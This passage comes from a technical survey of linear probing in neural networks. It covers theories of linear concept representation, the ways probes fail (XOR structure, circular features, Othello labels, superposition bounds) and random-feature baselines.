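These conditions also weaken the signal. The total-variation condition shrinks the differences that make up the entries of M. The coverage condition is even more restrictive. By Bayes' rule, if the same configuration is possible in two contexts, the log-odds of the chosen tokens can differ between those contexts by at most 2δ. Those log-odds determine the representation, so the two contexts' representations become the same as δ approaches zero. The proof therefore shows that the remainder becomes small, but not that it becomes small relative to the signal. The example in which tokens reveal everything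 has no remainder, yet it violates the total-variation condition as badly as possible.

Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions on a real model. They trained 27 probes for different concepts and rescaled the outputs to sum to one, as a proxy for the posterior. The total variation distances were between 0.08 and 0.29, and multiplying them by |log ε| gave at most 0.086. But the theorem requires ε to be near zero, and they estimated it at 0.75. The products were small partly because |log 0.75| is small. With ε at 0.01, the same distances would give products of up to 1.35.

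### From configurations to single concepts

Even with no remainder, the theorem is about whole configurations, while a probe tests one concept. With two binary concepts, the log-odds of the first are

log [p(1, 1 | x) + p(1, 0 | x)] − log [p(0, 1 | x) + p(0, 0 | x)]

In *Concept Component Analysis*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) object to the earlier theorem because a linear probe can only add up multiples of the four separate logarithms, and the logarithm of a sum does not generally have that form.

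If the concepts are independent given the context, the problem disappears because the expression reduces to log p(1, 1 | x) − log p(0, 1 | x), which is linear in the log posteriors. The 2025 paper argues that the concepts are nearly independent when the context leaves almost no doubt about the configuration, because the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the single-concept distributions approaches zero.

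But a small KL divergence is not enough, because it gives little weight to unlikely configurations. Suppose the concepts are "the text is in French" and "the next word is in French". Both hold with probability 0.998, neither holds with probability 0.001998, and each of the two cases where exactly one holds has a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is only 0.014, yet the log-odds of the first concept are 6.2, while the linear expression gives 13.8. A probe using the linear expression would identify the language correctly but be far too confident.

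The map A can also lose information. With m binary concepts there are 2^m configurations, so 13 concepts give 8,192, twice the size of a 4,096-dimensional representation. A linear probe can then compute only weighted sums of the log posteriors whose weights are combinations of the rows of M. These rows measure how much more likely each configuration is after one token than after another. If a concept needs a different weighted sum, no linear probe on the last layer can compute it, even if the theorem's approximation is exact.

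*Concept Component Analysis* replaces the configurations with single concepts:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ | x); log p(c₂ | x); …] + b

Thirteen binary concepts now need only 26 numbers, although a model with thousands of concepts could still have more concepts than dimensions. The main condition is that the context determines nearly every concept, so that the entropy of the configuration given the context approaches zero. Many contexts don't meet this condition. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves the ruler's gender open.

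The new proof also has the earlier difficulty with the signal, in a sharper form. To remove the remainder, it uses a lemma that the following expression approaches zero:

Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x)

But this expression is the signal itself, the part of the equation through which the concepts reach the representation.

### What the theory promises about probes

The 2025 paper derives its result on linear probes from pairs of inputs that differ in one concept. For a binary concept, and contexts that leave little doubt about the configuration, it gives

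f(x₁) − f(x₀) ≈ s v

where v is the same direction for every pair and s is a positive number. The contributions of all the other concepts cancel in the subtraction. Any probe whose weights satisfy w·v > 0 therefore gives the input with the concept a higher score than its partner.

An ordinary probing experiment requires more than ranking matched pairs correctly, because it applies one threshold to texts that differ in many ways. Suppose being in French adds 2 to a probe's score and being formal adds 3. The French text scores higher in every matched pair, but a formal English text scores 3 and an informal French one scores 2, so no threshold can separate the languages. The experimenter needs weights that make the score depend on language but not on formality. The result for pairs does not guarantee that such weights exist, and they may not if the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

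### Experiments on word pairs

Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which they could choose the latent variables. They generated data from random networks of binary variables, trained an MLP to predict hidden parts of the data from the rest, and fitted logistic regression to predict the latent variables from the MLP's representations. The regression's accuracy rose as they added observed variables, which leave less doubt about the latent ones. The results also held for different network structures with four to eight latent variables.

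For real models, they used 27 binary concepts from Park and colleagues, each with between 4 and 228 word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", or "April" and its French translation "avril". For each concept, they computed the average difference between the paired representations and, separately, the weights of a linear probe. They scaled all these vectors to unit length and took the dot product of every difference with every set of weights. The theory predicts values near 1 when both come from the same concept and lower values otherwise. The results came close to this pattern in LLaMA-2, Llama-3, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 models.

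The pattern also appeared when they computed the differences from half of the word pairs and trained the probes on the other half, and they compared it with a shuffled-label baseline. This is good evidence that a concept has a similar direction in different word pairs, but weaker evidence for the theorem. A heavily regularised probe points roughly along the difference between class means whatever produced the data, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Some pairs, such as "ant" and "black" or "bus" and "seats", also differ in much more than one concept. Nobody knows the true log posteriors, so no experiment on a real model can compare the representations with them.

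Liu and colleagues also used the probes to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rebuild each representation from a small number of features. If a feature captures a concept, it should correlate with the concept's posterior probability, which they estimated with a linear probe. For each concept, they took the best match among 32,768 features. The average correlations over the 27 concepts were all below 0.8.

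| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-1.4b | Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| Batch top-k | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| p-annealing | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Structured (the paper's own) | 0.752 | 0.771 |

Some of the individual correlations are less informative than they look. The highest, above 0.98 for the structured autoencoder, was for pronouns and their possessives, such as "he" and "his". That concept had only four word pairs, and with so many features, one may fit those eight words by chance.

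*Concept Component Analysis* applies the same test to a method that tries to recover each concept's log posterior without labels. Its best version had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, although p-annealing sparse autoencoders had scored higher in the 2025 paper. In tests on 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the method's features often did better than those of sparse autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both papers treat the linear probe as the correct answer, so neither comparison tests whether the concepts are linear.

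### Does training make concepts linear?

Liu and colleagues' explanation applies to any model that reached the right probabilities, however it was trained. Jiang and colleagues give training a larger role. They assume that concepts are binary and that each token reveals the value of every concept. A context fixes only some of these values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

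Their first result relies on matching log-odds. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" have the same value k, and so do those of "woman" against "man". Then

f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = k = f(x)·(g(woman) − g(man))

for all of these contexts. Two vectors that have the same dot product with every one of these f(x) must have the same projection onto the space that the f(x) span. Within that space, the two differences are therefore parallel.

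The log-odds match if all the concepts are independent, but in real text they often aren't. For example, "The nurse picked up" and "The miner picked up" both leave gender open but lead to different odds for "her" and "his". The result is also of limited use for probing because it covers only the space spanned by contexts that leave the concept open. The log-odds never vary across those contexts, so a probe has nothing to detect.

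The second result covers contexts that fix the concept. After a context that fixes the gender as female, the model should give male words a probability of zero. A softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps increasing the log-odds, just as a probe's weights keep growing on perfectly separated data. Gradient descent then converges to the direction that separates the two classes with the widest margin. If the representations of the contexts stay fixed, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" separate the same two groups of contexts, so they converge to the same direction.

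Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified loss, which includes only contexts that determine one concept and reveal nothing else. If the contexts' representations are also trained, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length, the difference between the female and male contexts converges to the same direction as the difference between the words. A linear probe for the context could then use the direction that separates the words.

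Simulations with three to seven concepts agreed with the theory, even though the concepts had random dependencies on one another. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 1.00, whether they came from context representations, token representations or one of each. In LLaMA-2, differences between French and Spanish versions of the same passage aligned better with French–Spanish word pairs than with most unrelated pairs, but the similarities were far below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

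### Concepts that vary by degree

Discrete variables suit concepts such as grammatical number better than quantities such as an object's redness. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) instead assumes that each observation X is an invertible, possibly very nonlinear function of a vector Z of continuous latent variables. An elementary concept is a direction a in the latent space, and its value for an observation is a·Z.

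They assume a general dataset and several filtered ones, each of which favours observations with particular values of some concepts. If the filters are varied enough, n + 2 datasets are typically enough to recover n such concepts, though not their order, scale or zero point. Recovering five concepts from a latent space with 1,000 dimensions would therefore take seven datasets, whereas earlier methods that recover the whole space need about 1,000. In synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the recovered values matched the true ones with an R² of 0.94 to 0.99.

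The proof starts from the log-odds that an observation belongs to a filtered dataset and not to the general one. For a filter on one concept, with noise of variance σ² and a target value t, these are

−(a·Z)²/(2σ²) + t(a·Z)/σ² + constant

The amount of red is linear in Z, but the log-odds of the label "medium red" are quadratic. A linear probe on Z may therefore fail to separate objects labeled "medium red" from those labeled "other", even though a linear regression on Z would predict the amount of red successfully.

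Rajendran and colleagues define concepts as linear in the latent space. When they apply their theory to language models, they assume that truthfulness is already linear, based on earlier experiments. Their theory therefore explains how to find linear concepts, but not why a language model would have them.

### The layers where probes work best

The explanations by Park, Liu, Jiang and their respective colleagues apply only to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which linear probes and interventions worked best in the middle layers. For sentiment and toxicity, their effectiveness peaked there and declined towards the end of the network. In a 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer was best for a group of concepts that included truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues say that extending their result to such layers is an open and harder problem.

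## How can a linear probe miss a concept that is present?

The simplest concept that a linear probe cannot recover is exclusive-or, where the answer depends on whether two properties match. Suppose a network stores two facts about a film review. Activation x₁ is 1 if the writer is sincere and −1 if sarcastic, and activation x₂ is 1 if the words are kind and −1 if unkind. The concept "the writer liked the film" is true when the product x₁x₂ is 1 and false when it is −1.

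| Review | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Liked the film? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, kind | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Sincere, unkind | 1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| Sarcastic, kind | −1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Sarcastic, unkind | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, a logistic probe on x₁ and x₂ learns nothing. Because the loss is convex, we only need to check that it is already at its minimum when the weights are zero. With w = 0 and b equal to the concept's overall log-odds, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is

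π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁)

where π is the share of inputs with the concept, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean representations with and without it. Here both means are (0, 0), so the slope is zero and the best probe gives every review a probability of 0.5.

The formula holds for any two-valued concept. With unlimited data, a logistic probe beats a constant guess exactly when the two class means differ. The means were also equal in the earlier example of classes with unequal variances.

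As in that example, another linear rule does better than the logistic probe. It answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, and is right for three of the four kinds of review. No linear rule is right for all four, because the two "yes" points have the same midpoint, and so the same average score, as the two "no" points. A probe that also receives the product x₁x₂ can classify every review correctly from that product alone, which is why Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes could recover grammatical agreement.

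In thousands of dimensions, two class means rarely coincide exactly. When a linear probe misses a concept in a real network, its score is therefore more likely to be above chance but too low than to be at chance.

### Distances between words

Syntax is a harder case because it concerns relations between words. In "The dog chased a cat", a dependency tree connects the verb to each noun and each noun to its article. Getting from "The" to "cat" takes three steps, through "dog" and "chased".

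No linear function of two words' vectors can give these distances. Such a function has the form w·hᵢ + v·hⱼ + b. Every word is at distance zero from itself, which reduces the function to w·(hᵢ − hⱼ). Swapping the two words changes the sign of this expression but must not change the distance, so the function would have to be zero for every pair.

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning therefore introduced the structural probe, which measures the distance between two words after a learned linear map B:

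d(i, j) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

The square of this distance is a quadratic function of the activations. Training adjusts B so that the distances match the number of steps between words in the tree as closely as possible. A standard algorithm then rebuilds the tree by connecting all the words with the shortest total length.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why a network should store syntax in a form that suits this particular distance. They kept the matrix B, so the probe had no extra weights, but used a distance from a radial-basis function (RBF) kernel:

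d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This distance levels off for words that are far apart. On multilingual BERT, the RBF probe recovered more of the trees' connections in all six languages tested. The share rose from 58.0 to 62.8 per cent in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 per cent in Tamil. Polynomial and sigmoid kernels gave no consistent improvement.

White and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. The RBF distance increases whenever the original distance does, so with the same B, both probes rank all pairs of words in the same order. Because the rebuilt tree depends only on that order, the original probe could have produced every tree that the RBF probe did.

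The improvement must come from how B was trained, so the original probe missed connections that it could have recovered with a different B. White and colleagues point out that the RBF distance is less sensitive to distant words, so training concentrates on close ones, which matter most for the tree's connections. They also added regularisation. In three of the six languages, the RBF probe was worse at ranking the distances between all pairs of words.

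### Circles and curves

A linear probe may find a concept with some labels and miss it with others, depending on the shape of the concept's representation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months, such as when working out which day is four days after Friday.

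Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle. A straight line can cut off any run of consecutive days, so a linear probe can recover "Saturday or Sunday" but not "Monday or Thursday", which have other days between them in both directions. By Cover's formula, a line can separate the "yes" days from the "no" days in 44 of the 128 possible labelings.

Predicting the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, also works badly. The best linear regression has an R² of 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbors on the circle but their numbers differ by six. Yet two linear probes, one for each coordinate of the circle, would together identify every day without error.

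The circle of months may come from the statistics of language. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which month names appear together in passages of Wikipedia. When they plotted the two main directions of variation, the months formed a circle, even though no neural network was involved. Researchers still dispute the exact shape in language models. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that leave the day uncertain between two options, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

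Lee and colleagues' survey lists other shapes, including spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and concentric layers for a token's position in a recurrent network. If the points fill these layers evenly, the class means coincide again.

Quantities such as dates can lie on curves that bend through several dimensions. Suppose a network stores a year z on a straight line. A linear probe can recover "after 1980" but not "in the 1980s", which is a middle range like "medium red" in the previous section. If the network also stores z², so that the line becomes a curve, the probe can use the score

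25 − (z − 1985)² = −z² + 3970z − 3,940,200

which is positive only between 1980 and 1990. This score is quadratic in the year but linear in the representation.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses this link between shape and labels to study the shape. An ordinary regression probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's "Manifold Probe" also searches for the target, a smooth function f of the year that a linear probe can predict as well as possible. It minimises

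Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in f

Requiring f to have mean 0 and variance 1 stops it from becoming constant. The method then looks for further functions that are uncorrelated with those it has already found.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Earlier work had shown that a linear probe can recover the release date. Modell found that a linear probe can also recover many other functions of the date, some more accurately than the date itself. Together, these functions roughly separate the decades. Using 17,381 places in the United States, Modell also found functions that pick out many of the individual states. Moving the activations along the curve for time changed the release years the model gave, which is evidence that the model uses this curve.

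### The choice of labels in Othello

Linear probes can also fail when researchers choose the wrong labels, as happened in a study of the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games. The model had eight layers and 512 activations per layer. It never received the rules or saw a board, but after training its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they removed one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game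 tree, from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20 per cent, which was only a little better than that of linear probes trained on an untrained network. They concluded that if the network represented the board at all, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

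An MLP probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was barely more accurate than a linear one, so it was not computing the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues then altered the trained network's activations until the MLP probe classified one disc as a different colour. After this change, the network's predicted moves were mostly legal on the altered board.

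In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels a linear probe was almost perfect.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, trained network | Lowest error, untrained network |
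|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| MLP (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | – |

A disc's colour is an exclusive-or of two simpler properties. Let x₁ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let x₂ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when x₁x₂ = 1. Since the players take turns, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black before one move and white before the next.

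In Nanda and colleagues' own test, the linear probe for colours was right about 75 per cent of the time. A probe that found every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would score about the same, 76.5 per cent, because 53 per cent of squares are empty and it would guess about half of the remaining 47 per cent correctly.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the more natural labels for this network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. It also finds that a linear probe with these labels works even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

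Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the directions that their probe found. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated method and 2.72 with unchanged activations. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

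Li and colleagues measured the linear probes' performance correctly, but their negative result was about colours, which a person watching the game would notice first. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give the example of a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects, a quantity that gravity depends on. The neuron represents the squared distance linearly and the distance itself nonlinearly.

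The original labels would have worked with separate probes for black's turns and white's turns, since "mine" and "black" mean the same thing whenever black is about to move. But an experimenter who tries enough labels can find one that works by luck. The Othello result is convincing because the rules of the game give a reason for the new labels, the probe was nearly perfect on unseen games, and the interventions worked.

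The probes were less accurate towards the end of the game. At that stage, the network often predicted legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recovered the full board. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether accuracy fell because the network has difficulty computing the full board late in the game or because it no longer needs to.

### Represented but not accessible

A linear probe can miss a concept even if people choose the right label and the concept has its own direction in the representation. This can happen in superposition, when a representation encodes more concepts than it has dimensions.

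Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Concepts are linearly represented if the representation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here zᵢ is the value of concept i for the input, and aᵢ is that concept's direction. This describes how the network encodes the concepts, whereas the definition that Lee and colleagues use concerns whether a linear function can predict a concept. Garg and colleagues call this predictability linear accessibility. A concept is linearly accessible if some weight vector wᵢ gives a score wᵢ·h that is always within a small tolerance ε of zᵢ.

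Substituting the sum into the score shows what can go wrong:

wᵢ·h = zᵢ(wᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(wᵢ·aⱼ), where the sum runs over all other concepts j

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. If the concepts' directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, each probe can be perpendicular to every direction except that of its own concept, which removes the interference. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy". The two directions may overlap, but a probe for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction still recovers the value of "cat" exactly. So the best probe for a concept doesn't always point along that concept's direction.

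When there are more concepts than dimensions, a linear probe can't recover all of them exactly. The smallest example has two concepts in one activation, h = z₁ − z₂. Suppose both values are usually zero and never negative. A positive h then almost always means that only z₁ is present, so max(h, 0) recovers z₁ almost perfectly. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the R² of a linear probe can't exceed 0.5 in such a case. Half of the variation in h comes from z₂, and a linear function of h can't remove it.

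The result also depends on the choice of target. A probe that only has to detect whether z₁ is present can place its threshold just above zero. It is then correct except when z₁ is very small or both concepts are present.

### How many dimensions are enough?

Superposition works because few concepts are active in any one input. A text about tax law, for example, rarely mentions penguins. Suppose at most k of m concepts are active at once. Garg and colleagues compared how many dimensions different methods need to recover every concept's value from any such combination. The formulas leave out constant factors, which for linear probes depend on the tolerance ε.

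| Method of recovery | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear | k² log m is enough |
| Linear | (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

The result for nonlinear recovery comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Among all the lists of concept values that would produce the observed h, the method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This list tends to have few active concepts, and for suitable directions it is exactly the right one.

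The number of concepts m appears only inside a logarithm, so even with linear probes m can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, doubling the number of active concepts k roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed for linear recovery, compared with roughly doubling it for nonlinear recovery.

The square arises because interference from the active concepts adds up. The total from k active concepts stays below ε if each contributes less than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d, so d must grow in proportion to (k/ε)². Garg and colleagues calculate that about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough, where ln is the natural logarithm.

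The proof that no choice of directions and probes can do much better uses the matrix of all the products wᵢ·aⱼ. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A known theorem implies that when d is too small, every large group of concepts contains a pair with interference above ε/k. Such pairs are then so numerous that at least one probe receives this much interference from 2k different concepts. At least k of these push the score in the same direction, so an input with those k concepts active produces an error larger than ε.

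Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for probes that only have to classify a concept as present or absent. Passing the score through an increasing function doesn't help either, because it doesn't change which of two inputs scores higher.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. The formula for nonlinear recovery gives about 920 dimensions, while the lower bound for linear recovery is about 20,000. Many language models have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

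These numbers come from setting the unknown constants to one, so they show how the requirements scale, not how many dimensions a real model needs. In the researchers' simulations, nonlinear recovery needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives without its constant, which would be about 1,840 here. Linear recovery with Garg and colleagues' random directions would need about 2.2 million dimensions at a tolerance of 0.5.

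### Typical inputs are easier

The lower bound applies to probes that must work for every possible combination of active concepts, including the most unlucky ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. Take one fixed set of k active concepts, choose all the directions at random, and require every concept's score to be within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Without noise, it is enough to have

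d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required number of dimensions now grows with k instead of k². For the same million concepts, with 100 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, less than a hundredth of the 2.2 million needed to guarantee success for every combination.

Even this is a demanding standard for a probing experiment, because it requires a million probes to be right at the same time, while an experimenter usually tests only one. Suppose that the directions are random, the representation has 4,096 dimensions and each of the 100 active concepts has a value of 1. Each of the other active concepts then adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/64 to the probe's score, and the combined error has a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is wrong only when the combined error is more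 than 3.2 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.07 per cent of the time.

This probe would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate on a test set in which both labels were equally common. But running a million such probes on a single text would produce about 690 false alarms along with 100 correct detections. An ordinary probe for any one concept can therefore work very well even when the network has far too few dimensions for every concept to be linearly accessible in Garg and colleagues' sense.

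Vompa's simulations supported the theory in smaller systems, with up to 24 active concepts, 4,096 concepts in total and 512 dimensions. The argument's main weakness is that it assumes directions are random and unrelated to which concepts occur together. In real networks, related concepts often have similar directions. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, and interference between related words often helped. For example, "December" raised the score for "Christmas", which was usually correct because the two words often appear together. Such interference becomes a problem when concepts occur in an unusual combination, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July".

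### Testing new combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested unusual combinations using synthetic data in which they knew every concept's value. For each example, they drew a few active concepts, gave each a random value between 0 and 1, and compressed the full list of concept values into fewer dimensions with a random matrix. The label was whether the first concept's value was above 0.5.

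In the training data, whenever the first concept was active, all the other active concepts came from the first half of the list. In the test data, the first concept was always active, but the other active concepts came from the second half. A probe could therefore do well in training by using the other first-half concepts to predict the first concept, but this would not help on the test.

They compared the linear probe with sparse coding, a nonlinear method from compressed sensing. Given a matrix W whose columns are the estimated directions of the concepts, sparse coding finds the list of values z that minimises

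½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ controls how strongly the method favours lists with few active concepts. A logistic classifier then predicts the label from z. The researchers ran this method once with the true directions and once with directions that it had to learn from unlabelled activations.

With the true directions, accuracy on the new combinations was about 0.97 from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the information was present throughout. With learned directions and up to 500 concepts, sparse coding scored 0.92 and the linear probe 0.83. The difference was larger in a separate test with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, where the scores were 0.88 and 0.68.

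The linear probe and the classifier on top of sparse coding learned from the same biased data, so the bias alone does not explain the linear probe's errors. The linear probe works directly on the compressed representation, where the concepts' directions overlap. Once sparse coding gives each concept its own coordinate, the classifier can use the first concept's coordinate without using those of the concepts that accompany it.

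With thousands of concepts, however, the linear probe did better than sparse coding with learned directions, because sparse coding could no longer find the right directions. At 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. A linear probe avoids this problem because it has labels for the one concept it needs and does not have to find the others. So a nonlinear method that could recover a concept in principle may still do worse than a linear probe in practice.

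Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how well the methods predicted human labels. They used eight text-classification datasets, with topics including occupations, product reviews, programming languages and news.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B (mean accuracy) | Pythia-70M (mean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, learned directions | 95.79% | 92.38% |
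| Linear probe on activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 94.63% | 92.21% |

Sparse coding beat the linear probe by only 0.17 percentage points in each model, and on Gemma it did better on six of the eight datasets. The linear probe therefore recovered these concepts almost as well as a method designed for superposition. However, the training and test texts came from the same datasets, and no public benchmark for natural text keeps known combinations of concepts out of the training data. The results don't show whether the same linear probes would fail on unusual combinations like those they handled poorly in the synthetic data.

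## Can an untrained or random network pass the test?

A linear probe can recover many concepts from an untrained network with random weights, sometimes better than from the trained network. Random layers often pass on information that was already easy to read in the input. If the layers are wide enough, they also compute so many nonlinear functions of the input that some weighted sum of those functions comes close to the concept.

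Take the film reviews from the previous section. The writer liked the film when x₁ (sincere or sarcastic) matched x₂ (kind or unkind), and no linear probe on x₁ and x₂ could classify all four kinds of review. Now add three neurons whose weights have nothing to do with the concept:

n₁ = max(2x₁ + x₂, 0), n₂ = max(−x₁ + 2x₂, 0), n₃ = max(−x₁ − 2x₂, 0)

| Review | (n₁, n₂, n₃) | Score 4n₁ + 3n₂ + 5n₃ − 12 | Liked the film? |
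|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, kind | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | yes |
| Sincere, unkind | (1, 0, 1) | −3 | no |
| Sarcastic, kind | (0, 3, 0) | −3 | no |
| Sarcastic, unkind | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | yes |

A linear probe on the three neurons is now right every time. If all the weights come from the same bell curve, three neurons are enough in 15 cases out of 16. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe could have fitted any labels on these four points. But the four points are the only possible inputs, so the probe will also be right about every future review.

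### Why wide random layers work

The general result comes from the theory of random features, which Rahimi and Recht developed in 2007. Write ψ_ω(x) for the output of one neuron with random weights ω, and combine d such neurons into a representation:

f(x) = (1/√d) (ψ_ω₁(x), …, ψ_ω_d(x))

The dot product f(x)·f(x′) is then an average over d neurons. As d grows, it approaches the kernel κ(x, x′), a fixed measure of how similar the two inputs are. A linear probe on enough random neurons can therefore approximate the functions that a kernel method can learn with κ.

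Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition about k concepts z₁, …, z_k. The inputs must come from a compact space (roughly, a closed and bounded one), and the kernel must be continuous and bounded. No neuron's output may exceed K in size. Finally, each concept must be a weighted average of the outputs of all possible neurons,

z_j(x) = E_ω[β_j(ω) ψ_ω(x)], with E_ω[β_j(ω)²] ≤ R²

In technical terms, the concept belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space and has a norm of at most R. Suppose that the number of neurons satisfies

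d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random weights, some linear map W predicts the concepts with an average squared error E‖Wf(x) − z(x)‖² of at most ε.

The proof treats the network's d neurons as a random sample, like the people in an opinion poll, and uses them to estimate the average over all possible neurons. The expected squared error of this estimate is at most K²R²/d per concept. Markov's inequality then limits the probability that a random draw of weights gives a squared error above ε. With one concept, K = 1, R = 3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1,800 neurons.

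R is small for smooth functions and large for abrupt ones, and doubling it quadruples the bound. Recovering "the object is on the left" may take few random neurons, while recovering "the object is a dolphin" may take far more than any real network has. The proposition also shows only that a good W exists, and finding it still takes labelled examples.

### Two representations behind one probe score

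A high probe score is therefore compatible with two very different representations. In one, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the concepts account for most of the variation in the activations:

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + e(x), with E‖e(x)‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖²

Here z̃ holds the concepts, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and μ is a constant. The remainder e is uncorrelated with the concepts, and σ² limits its variance relative to theirs. If the concepts are an object's two coordinates and σ² is small, the representations lie close to a plane.

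In the other, the "kernel machine", a linear probe can still recover the concepts, but they are a small part of a rich nonlinear expansion of the input, which curves through many other dimensions that the probe ignores. Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions from such a representation to work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unusual ones or new combinations of concepts. They have not yet tested this prediction for interventions.

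They propose three measurements to tell the two apart. A representation with two activations illustrates these measurements. The first activation is a concept z with variance 1, and the second is an unrelated quantity with variance 9. A probe recovers z perfectly, so its ordinary or "forward" R² is 1.

Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards, from the concepts to the activations:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Vz(x) − c‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

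where V and c are the best linear map and constant. In the example, z explains one tenth of the total variance, so the reverse R² is 0.1.

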